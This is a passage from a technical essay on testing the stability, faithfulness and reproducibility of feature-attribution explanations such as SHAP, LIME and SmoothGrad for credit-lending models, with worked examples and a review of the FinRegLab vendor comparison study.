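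In the example, moving from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces the attribution by 100% and the debt ratio by 3.9%, which gives a result of 25.5 whether the debt ratio is written as a fraction or a percentage. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 gives no result, because the formula divides by the original attribution, which is 0. The measure also depends on where a scale starts. For a 40-year-old born in 1986, one year is 2.5% of her age but 0.05% of her year of birth, so a model that uses birth years can appear about 50 times less stable than an equivalent model that uses ages.

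Agarwal and colleagues also argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, even if the inputs are close together, so they propose two further measures with the same numerator. Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into a predicted class. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal activations, so it requires access to them. In one small neural network, some neighbouring inputs had the same predicted class as the original, but their activations resembled those of the other class.

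All three measures compare only inputs with the same predicted class. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, follows this rule for relative input stability and by default returns no score if the prediction changes. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, the rule excludes cases where the decision changes but still includes a jump in risk from 0.6 to 0.9, because the applicant is refused either way.

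Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on German Credit, criminal defendants' records and census income data. They used 100 cases from each dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. No explainer was completely stable. When they took the model's behaviour into account, SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7%.

SmoothGrad's stability comes partly from its design. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's explanations change by at most *G*/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where *G* is the size of the model's steepest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider area around the applicant. A lender could therefore improve its stability score by making its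 explanations less specific to each person.

### Newer scores and their pass marks

A lender or regulator needs a pass mark as well as a score to approve or reject an explainer. Three proposals from 2026 show how hard it is to justify a pass mark.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which uses the average change in an explanation instead of the largest:

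$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the average distance between the original explanation and those produced after small random changes. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, model updates, population shifts and the passage of time. An average is easier to estimate than a maximum because more draws make the estimate more precise instead of pushing it upwards. If every distance lies between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 740 draws for a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, although its table lists about 600.

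The index has no natural pass mark, because it depends on the unit of the attributions. In the decision-tree example, 45% of random draws between 0.39 and 0.59 fall above the split, so the average change is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 and the index is 0.88. If the lender reports risk in percentage points, the average change is 13.5 and the index is 0.07. Normalising the attributions first would remove the dependence on the unit, but a pass mark would still depend on the chosen distance and on how much noise the tester adds.

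Sengupta and colleagues compared explainers on brain recordings, smartphone motion data and Norwegian electricity demand. The results are hard to interpret. On all three datasets, random attributions changed less over time than SHAP or integrated gradients, but changed far more than either under input noise. One average distance for SHAP is reported as −0.29, although a distance can't be negative. Their own method, MCIR, scores perfectly throughout, but they note that its drift is zero by construction.

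In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) use "stability" to describe results from repeated runs on an unchanged input, rather than the effect of changing the input slightly. They run the explainer 50 times and calculate the attribution separability of each pair of features, which is how little their attributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold. They use a threshold of 0.9 and say that no threshold is best for every purpose.

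For normal distributions with equal spread, their formula for the separation between two features is (2Φ(*z*) − 1)/Φ(*z*), where *z* is half the gap between the features' average attributions, in standard deviations, and Φ is again the normal probability. The table uses this formula to convert the four thresholds they tried into the chance that a single run puts the two features in the wrong order, assuming independent errors.

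| Threshold | Gap needed, in standard deviations | Chance of the wrong order in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 2.67 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 3.34 | 1% |

A lender could justify a threshold of 0.9 by deciding that a 3% risk of swapping two features is acceptable, which is at least a reason others could debate. But the threshold is too strict for a lender that averages many runs, because averaging 50 runs can establish the order of two features even when their scores from individual runs overlap heavily.

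Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and two other methods on four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's *k*-stability was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. On two datasets, SHAP gave practically the same attributions in every run and so achieved perfect separation. The researchers acknowledge that an explainer unconnected to the model could do the same.

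*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) gives "stability" yet another meaning. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features, which is stable if revealing a few more features to the model rarely changes the prediction. LIME and SHAP can select similar sets with very different scores. Because "stability" has several meanings, a lender that reports a "stability score" has to say which change it tested.

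Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) combine stability with faithfulness in the third proposal, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They add random noise to an input ten times and measure how much the relative importance of its features changes. They also remove the most important features and measure the effect on the prediction. Their Trust Score is the average of the two results. They tried it on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features.

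SHAP had the highest robustness score, 0.978, on an XGBoost model. But for some cases SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. The researchers added a tiny constant to make the calculation possible, which turns an all-zero explanation into one that gives every feature an equal share. Two such explanations match perfectly, so all-zero explanations can raise the score.

The faithfulness half has a more basic problem, because its formula contradicts its stated meaning. If removing the top features reduces a prediction from 0.8 to 0.2, the explanation evidently found important features, but it scores only 0.25. If the prediction does not change, the explanation scores 1. The Trust Score can therefore be high for an explanation that is empty and irrelevant. Ralinirina and colleagues say that the equal weights are a matter of judgement. They offer no pass mark, and any pass mark would be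 meaningless until someone corrects the formula.

### When an explanation should change

An explainer that always returns the same list of features is perfectly stable but useless. Sengupta and colleagues included one in their tests, and it scored the maximum of 1 even though its top features had no predictive value. A gradient method whose top features predicted the outcome well scored only 0.21 for stability over time.

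A correct explanation, by contrast, may have to be unstable. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if a model's output jumps at some input, an explainer whose attributions always change at least in proportion to the output cannot be stable there. Shapley values have this property, because their sum always changes by exactly as much as the output. With *d* features, it follows that

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\ \ge\ \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt d}$$

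The two sides are equal when every attribution changes by the same amount. For a model with 16 features, if risk jumps by 0.3 between two applicants, the attributions must change by at least 0.075, however close the applicants are. If an explainer's attributions change by less, they must be wrong for at least one applicant.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised this difficulty and suggested that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. A scientist using the model to study the world may want an explanation that is steadier than the model and shows only the stable influences. A refusal notice needs the first kind of explanation, because it must give the factors that the lender actually considered. If the model treats debt ratios of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, the notice should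 reflect that, and any complaint about the sharp boundary should be directed at the model rather than the explanation.

The usual reply to the objection is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output, as relative output stability does. The SmoothGrad result supports this because its limit rises with the model's steepest gradient, so the same explainer can be less stable on a steeper model. For Shapley values, a simpler version divides the change in the attributions by the change in the output. Both are in the same unit, so the ratio does not depend on how the inputs are scaled. In the decision-tree example, the ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1 for every pair of inputs on opposite sides of the split. The constant explainer gets 0, which is below the minimum of 1/√*d*, so it fails.

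This comparison does not work when the reasons change but the output does not. Suppose a model scores applicants separately on debts and missed payments and outputs the higher score. One applicant scores 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores 0.50 and 0.51. The output is 0.51 for both, but the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, but dividing by the change in output would mean dividing by zero. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) barely change, from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.26).

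How much an explanation should change therefore depends on the measurand. If it is practical to calculate the measurand precisely for both inputs, I think the best comparison is between its change and the explanation's. Suppose the exact Shapley value for debts rises from 0 to 0.30 across the split, and a lender's explainer gives 0.04 and 0.25. The explainer's value rises by only 0.21, so the explainer would look more stable than an exact calculation, even though both of its values are wrong.

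## Testing whether an explanation is correct

In the last example, the exact Shapley values showed that the lender's attributions were wrong, but testers seldom have a correct answer for comparison. A lender can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but no later event reveals why the model made that prediction. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, nobody would need to estimate which features matter to a model if they already knew.

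An explanation can be correct in two senses. The first is that it accurately calculates the quantity it is meant to measure. Testers of credit models can often check this. With 16 features and 100 background rows, calculating exact Shapley values for one applicant requires about 6.6 million model outputs, which is practical for a small model and a sample of applicants. The second is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that its top features are the ones the model relies on. Researchers have no agreed definition of "relies on", so they have developed several substitutes for a right answer to test against.

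### Removing the top features

If an explanation is faithful, replacing its top features with neutral values should change the output a lot. A common test removes the features one at a time, most important first, and averages the fall in the output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)$$

AOPC, or "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop in a model's prediction as parts of the input are removed. The average includes the original input, which has a drop of 0. If the predicted risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the score is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.33. Testers average this score over many cases, and a higher score counts as better.

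The neutral value that replaces a removed feature can decide which explainer does better in a test. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.1 for each missed payment plus 0.4 times the debt ratio. An applicant with three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.9 scores 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. Explainer A ranks missed payments first, and explainer B ranks the debt ratio first. A tester replaces each explainer's top feature with either zero or the average applicant's value, which is 0.5 for both features, and favors the explainer whose feature lowers the score more. Using zero lowers the score by 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B, so B does better, but using the average lowers it by 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so A does better.

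| Replacement value | Fall in score without missed payments (A's choice) | Fall in score without debt ratio (B's choice) | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 0.36 | B |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.16 | A |

Both explainers may be right. For this model, the falls in the table are also the exact Shapley values relative to the two baselines, so the explainer whose baseline matches the replacement value does better on the test. A tester can make the baseline and replacement value match, but then they cannot use the same test for explainers with different baselines.

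Removing features one at a time can also miss important ones. If either large debts or a missed payment is enough for a refusal, and an applicant has both, removing just one doesn't change the decision. The test would therefore show no effect for either feature, although each has a Shapley value of 0.5 relative to a borrower with neither problem.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that in practice, too, the replacement value can change which explainer ranks first. On 10,000 small photographs, they scored four explainers and an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using the model. The best explainer was one that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value when they replaced the most relevant pixels with the average colour, but SHAP came first when they used random colours.

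They also removed the least relevant pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the explainer is good. The ranking of explainers should therefore have stayed roughly the same, but it reversed, and the edge detector was in the top two. The edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of a single colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information.

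Like marginal filling, removal can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a test uses inputs that break the domain's rules, two models that agree on every valid input can receive different scores. In their experiments on network attacks, they kept the test the same but changed the artificial inputs the explainers used. LIME's faithfulness score, a correlation between attributions and the effects of removal, changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. For neural networks, integrated gradients scored higher than DeepLIFT with the standard inputs (0.57 against 0.51) and lower with the rule-based ones (0.43 against 0.54).

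Removal tests can also fail to distinguish between explainers. In the malnutrition study by Ralinirina and colleagues, the average score for SHAP on an XGBoost model was 0.620 whether they removed three of the 83 features or 82, and LIME's scores were almost identical. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence, but the scores could also mean that the first three features already decided the prediction and both explainers had found them.

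### Retraining the model without them

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They ran an explainer on every training and test image, replaced a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the explainer had found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate.

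A control experiment shows why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network was 76.68% accurate on intact images. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images were unlike those the first network was trained on, rather than because information was lost.

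Common explainers did poorly. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad was no better. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad measures how much they vary across noisy copies of the image.

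A basic limitation of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the explainer explained. Suppose savings and account balance carry the same information, and a lender's model uses only savings. Once savings is removed, a retrained model can switch to the balance. Accuracy then stays the same, so a correct explanation looks wrong. ROAR also scores an explainer over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation for a single applicant is correct.

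Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and the full study needed 540 modified datasets. A later variant, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), avoids retraining and so uses about 99% less computation, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023).

A more serious objection is that an attribution map can score better without containing more information about how the model works. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it cannot add such information. Yet in the 2026 version of their work, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

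The likely reason is that blurring makes the test remove compact patches instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left the retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it 28% accurate. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of that success may have come from the shape of the removed areas.

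A counterexample by Song and colleagues also applies to tabular data. In it, the correct label always equals the first of two features, and the explainer names either the first or the second, depending on the model. Replacing the explainer's answer with a rule that always names the first feature improves the ROAR score, even though the answer no longer depends on the model. A lender's explainer could therefore score well by always naming the best predictor of default in the data, even if the lender's model didn't use it.

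### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a less ambitious kind of test, based on the idea that an explanation should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations before and after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the original labels.

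Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

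Other researchers soon disputed how much these results prove. Some showed that integrated gradients clearly passes when the comparison keeps the signs. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the lingering outline to the step that multiplies a gradient by the input, which copies the input's structure into the map. They also found that the conclusions for images do not apply directly to text.

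Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both changed when the model was random, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. In ordinary photographs with one central object, a random network and a trained one may both respond most to that object.

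Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make the most fundamental criticism, which is that the test rewards noise. Testers often compare maps *A* and *B* with the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. Apart from small constants, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where σ<sub>*AB*</sub> is the covariance of the two maps and σ<sub>*A*</sub>² and σ<sub>*B*</sub>² are their variances. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get the lowest similarity and therefore the best test result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may be one reason they do well.

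Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. Suppose the first layer of a lender's network ignores postcodes. The upper layers then receive no information about postcodes, so the correct attribution for postcodes is zero both before and after randomisation. An explainer that gave postcodes a large attribution after randomisation would appear more sensitive to the model, but it would be wrong. This defence does not apply when every layer is randomised, a test that guided backpropagation also failed.

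In one set of experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly in randomisation tests but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients in a removal test that replaced image patches with blurred copies, so the two kinds of test can rank the same explainers in opposite orders. It seems reasonable to use randomisation tests to reject an explainer that gives the same explanation for a trained model and a fully random one, but not to rank the explainers that pass. Passing may also not be hard. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a small modification, based on comparing the gradients for all possible labels, that lets two failing explainers pass.

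### Building cases with known answers

Testers can also create data in which they know the important features. Hooker and colleagues used this approach to check ROAR. They generated cases with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Removing the useless features without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

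Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that a model may not use the features that its designers made decisive in the data. If the label depends on *x*<sub>1</sub> but *x*<sub>2</sub> is nearly a copy of it, a trained model may use *x*<sub>2</sub> instead. An explainer that correctly reports this fails a test that expects *x*<sub>1</sub>.

A tester can avoid this by writing the model herself instead of training it. She still has to define the right answer as the quantity the explainer is meant to measure. In the earlier example, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, slopes and contributions rank the features in opposite orders for the case (1, 5), so an answer key based on the coefficients would mark a correct SHAP calculation as wrong.

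Hand-written models are also much simpler than the ones that need explaining. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make images with known saliency maps, but could do so only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate how explainers and tests behaved on more complex ones. Known-answer tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying an explainer. If SHAP software gives the wrong values for a three-feature formula, nobody should use it on a credit model, but correct values for that formula are only weak evidence about its sampling error with 16 features.

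### Whether the tests are reliable

Since every test has weaknesses, Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests at least give consistent results. They borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether different raters agree when they assess the same people. They treated each image as a rater, because a faithfulness test ranks the explainers separately for every image.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree:

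$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>*/*D<sub>e</sub>*, where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. If they are 0.42 and 0.60, alpha is 0.30, so the rankings disagree 30% less than random ones would. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

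The table gives the results for the four explainers, without the edge detector.

| Faithfulness test | Alpha with average colour | Alpha with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 100 pixels, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Removing 100 pixels, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with effects of removing single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the highest value in the study, 0.48, was well below 0.65, and it came from a ranking that included the edge detector. The detector did consistently badly on that test, which made the rankings look more consistent.

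Different tests of faithfulness also gave inconsistent results. For SHAP, scores on the single-pixel test had no correlation with scores on the test that removes the most relevant pixels first. When Tomsett and colleagues changed only the colour that replaced the removed pixels in the second test, the correlation between its two versions ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, depending on the explainer. They studied one network and one set of photographs, and they present the results as proof that such tests can be unreliable, but not that they always are.

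Alpha may be low because the test is noisy or because different explainers really are better for different images, and the statistic cannot separate these causes. A high alpha does not prove that the test is valid, since a test that ranked explainers alphabetically would score 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts the same statistics, likewise treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by training the models differently, which does not help anyone testing explanations of an existing model.

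The averages over all 10,000 images had error bars almost too narrow to see, but the explainers' rankings varied greatly from image to image. The explainer that is most faithful on average could therefore still give a particular user a bad explanation.

### Testing the tests

Hedström and colleagues developed a broader method for checking such tests, which they call meta-evaluation. They argue that nobody can directly establish whether a test measures what it should, because that would require right answers that are missing. Researchers can instead check two minimum requirements. A test's scores should barely change when a tiny disturbance leaves the model's decision unchanged, and change a lot when a large disturbance overturns it.

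To assess tests of explanations, researchers disturb either the input or the model's weights and measure the effect on the scores and on the rankings. Each kind of disturbance gives four numbers between 0 and 1, and their average is the test's mark. For example, when the weights were disturbed on ImageNet, a removal test called Pixel-Flipping got 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, which average 0.774. Its average mark over both kinds of disturbance was 0.70, compared with 0.48 for a test that correlates attributions with the effects of removal. None of the ten tests got a perfect mark.

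One of the four numbers is the average p-value from a statistical comparison of scores before and after a tiny disturbance. Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as ideal, but if the disturbance only moves scores up and down at random, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Pixel-Flipping's 0.515 is therefore about what a resilient test should get, and the best overall mark to expect from such a test is about 0.875.

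A test can also get a good mark without measuring faithfulness. A measure of sparseness got 0.64, which is higher than the correlation test's mark. Sparseness only records how concentrated an explanation is on a few features, and those can be the wrong features.

Researchers often program the same test differently, so shared toolkits provide common code. Quantus covers six categories of tests: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, localisation (whether attributions fall on a known object), randomisation, complexity, and agreement with mathematical axioms. OpenXAI, released in 2022, also provides common datasets, trained models and public leaderboards.

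Quantus makes published scores easier to reproduce, but a tester still has to choose a test and its settings. In one example from Hedström and colleagues, who used Quantus code throughout, plain gradients ranked first or last among three explainers depending on the faithfulness test. A lender that reports a Quantus score should therefore name the test, the replacement value and the number of features removed, and ideally choose all three before seeing any results.

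### What attributions cannot reveal

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about how a model's output would change if one feature changed, such as whether a higher income would reduce an applicant's risk. Their theorem covers explainers that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

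Two models with a single feature illustrate the problem. In both, the feature's baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. In model A, risk rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 at the applicant's value and keeps rising beyond it. In model B, risk rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 0.3 at the applicant's value and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 in both models, but a slightly higher feature value would increase the applicant's risk in model A and reduce it in model B.

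Anyone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for both models. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer that a decision rule can guarantee for every model whose output rises near the applicant, and let *q* be the same for every model whose output falls. The theorem states that

$$p+q\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

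The theorem assumes first that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes in question, and that the feature can vary throughout that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple bent line further away. Most neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. If the tester knows that a model is linear, its attributions do reveal the direction of each effect.

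The theorem alone does not show that attributions often mislead people, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested how well attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods performed close to guessing.

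*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. This might help when several columns of a loan application describe the same thing, although an applicant would learn only which group mattered, not which item in it.

Despite the theorem, SHAP can still be right about what it measures. A Shapley value of 0.3 can exactly describe how much a feature contributed to the difference between an applicant and the background. That may be enough for a refusal notice, which must give the reasons for a decision and need not advise the applicant on what to change. But Alice would naturally read "savings status" as a suggestion to save more, and the attribution does not support that reading even if every rerun gives the same list.

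A more direct way to find out how changing an input would affect a model's output is to make the change and query the model. For very small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries can detect whether a model is sensitive to a set of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the output never changes faster than a known limit. Checking one feature takes far fewer queries. A lender that wants to tell Alice whether more savings would help can raise the savings figure in her application, leave everything else the same and run the model again.

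## Comparing results from different testers

One tester can carry out all the checks described so far, but measuring reproducibility takes at least two, each explaining the same decisions with their own set-up. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest comparison of this kind in lending. FinRegLab ran the study with researchers at Stanford's business school, first published it in 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

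### Nine lists of reasons for each applicant

The researchers trained four models on credit bureau records of Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used 652. Each model predicted an applicant's risk of defaulting on a card within two years, and the researchers treated any predicted risk above 10% as a refusal.

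Seven companies that sell tools for explaining and managing models took part, but only five completed the task of naming reasons. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, they named four "drivers", the features most responsible for the refusal. The research team added four lists of its own, using open-source software.

| Explainer and ranking rule | Lists from companies | Lists from the research team |
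|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values ("signed") | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP, largest absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, largest positive values | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, largest absolute values | 1 | 1 |

The companies were free to measure different quantities. Each chose its own settings, and one considered only continuous features whose effect always ran in the same direction, so it could never give a yes-or-no feature as a reason. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, suggests that different versions of SHAP and different sampling methods could also change the answers. The study therefore measures how much reasons vary between vendors, which is broader than how closely testers agree when they measure the same quantity.

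The choice of applicants also complicates the comparison. The XGBoost model would refuse all 3,000, but the other models would approve some of them, so in those cases the testers were explaining a refusal that had not happened.

### Two tests without a right answer

The researchers had no correct list to check the nine lists against, so they designed two substitute tests. The nearest-neighbour test looks for other applicants with almost the same values for the four features listed as drivers. If the model approves one of these neighbours, something other than those four features must have mattered to the refusal. A good list should therefore have few approved neighbours.

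The perturbation test changes the four drivers in the applicant's favour and measures how far the predicted risk falls. In the main version, each numerical feature moves by one standard deviation, within the range found in the data. Yes-or-no features always switch, even if that makes things worse for the applicant. The researchers also ran both tests on four random features. They also perturbed the four features most closely correlated with the named drivers, to see whether a tool had picked the right feature from a group of similar ones.

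| Source of the four drivers | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, signed SHAP was clearly better in both tests, and its drivers always had more effect than their closest correlates. LIME was only slightly better than random features in the first test and slightly worse in the second.

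The ranking rule strongly affected the results. On the complex models, the two SHAP lists that ranked features by absolute value had 15–24% approved neighbours, compared with 3–6% for the four signed lists. An absolute ranking can include a feature that lowered the applicant's risk, and matching on that feature tends to find good borrowers. Two vendors could therefore calculate identical attributions but, if they ranked them differently, send applicants different reasons, with one set much worse than the other.

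The two tests gave conflicting results on the logistic regression. LIME had twice as many approved neighbours as signed SHAP, but changing LIME's drivers reduced the risk more. This may be because LIME identifies steep slopes, which score well on the perturbation test, while SHAP measures contributions relative to a background.

Each test also has its own weakness. Suppose a model uses savings but ignores account balance, and the two are nearly identical in the data. If a tool wrongly names the balance, the neighbours with similar balances will also have similar savings. The model will refuse them too, so the tool will pass the nearest-neighbour test. The perturbation test would catch this mistake, because changing the balance alone doesn't change the predicted risk.

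The perturbation test combines two skills, identifying the right features and knowing which direction of change would help the applicant. The companies had to state the direction themselves, but for the random and correlated features, the researchers took it from SHAP. A tool could therefore lose to random features by getting the direction wrong, even if it had named the right features.

The evidence against LIME is also limited, because the result covers 3,000 applicants but only two implementations. Two of the three LIME lists came from the research team's open-source software, using different ranking rules.

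Even the best lists explained only part of each refusal. On the complex models, changing the four signed-SHAP drivers brought an average of 13% of refused applicants below the 10% threshold. Some applicants started far above the threshold, and in a model with 652 features, any four may have little influence. A notice with four reasons can be correct and still leave out most of what led to the decision.

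### How far the lists agreed

For the complex models, two signed-SHAP lists for the same applicant shared an average of 1.79 of their four drivers, and two LIME lists shared 0.31. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.38 for signed SHAP and 1.14 for LIME. Part of the difference comes from the number of features available. Two random selections of four features share an average of 4 × 4/652 = 0.02 features when 652 are available, and 4 × 4/44 = 0.36 when 44 are.

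An applicant who received signed-SHAP lists from two different testers would therefore see more than half of her reasons change, even though both testers used the same kind of explainer on the same model. Changing the model had a larger effect. When Blattner and colleagues used the same tool to produce signed-SHAP lists for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only about 1.2 of the four drivers matched.

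The LIME figure implies that the ranking rule mattered there too. With only three pairs of LIME lists averaging 0.31 shared drivers, no pair can have shared more than 0.93. One of those pairs is the research team's own two lists. If both came from the same run, switching from signed to absolute values replaced at least three of the four drivers on average.

Testers who gave advice agreed even less than testers who gave reasons. In a second task, companies suggested changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, two companies' suggestions had no feature in common for 88% of applicants. There can be several routes to approval, so different suggestions aren't necessarily errors, but many of the routes were impractical. The company with the highest success rate on that model got 98% of applicants approved by changing an average of 235 features each.

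### Why grouping features raises agreement

Some of the disagreement was over closely related features. If one vendor names payments 30 days late and another names payments 60 days late, their lists don't match, although both point to missed payments. Lenders often group such features under a broader reason before they write to applicants. Blattner and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with three grouping schemes: 14 categories for the kind of information, four for the type of loan, and 56 for combinations of the two.

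Agreement rose, but it would also have risen for random lists, because there are fewer categories than features. Suppose there are *c* equally large categories and each driver falls into one at random. Let *X* be the number of a list's four drivers that fall into a particular category. Two lists have a *k*th match there only if both have at least *k* drivers in it, so the expected number of matches is

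$$E=c\sum_{k=1}^{4}P(X\ge k)^2$$

With four categories, this is 4 × (0.6836² + 0.2617² + 0.0508² + 0.0039²) = 2.15, so two random lists would match on more than half of their drivers on average. To correct for chance, a tester can subtract *E* from the observed agreement and divide the result by 4 − *E*, the largest possible difference. The table shows the corrected agreement for the complex models.

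| Level of comparison | Signed SHAP, matches out of 4 | LIME, matches out of 4 | Expected by chance | Signed SHAP, corrected | LIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 652 features | 1.79 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 44% | 7% |
| 56 categories | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 50% | 28% |
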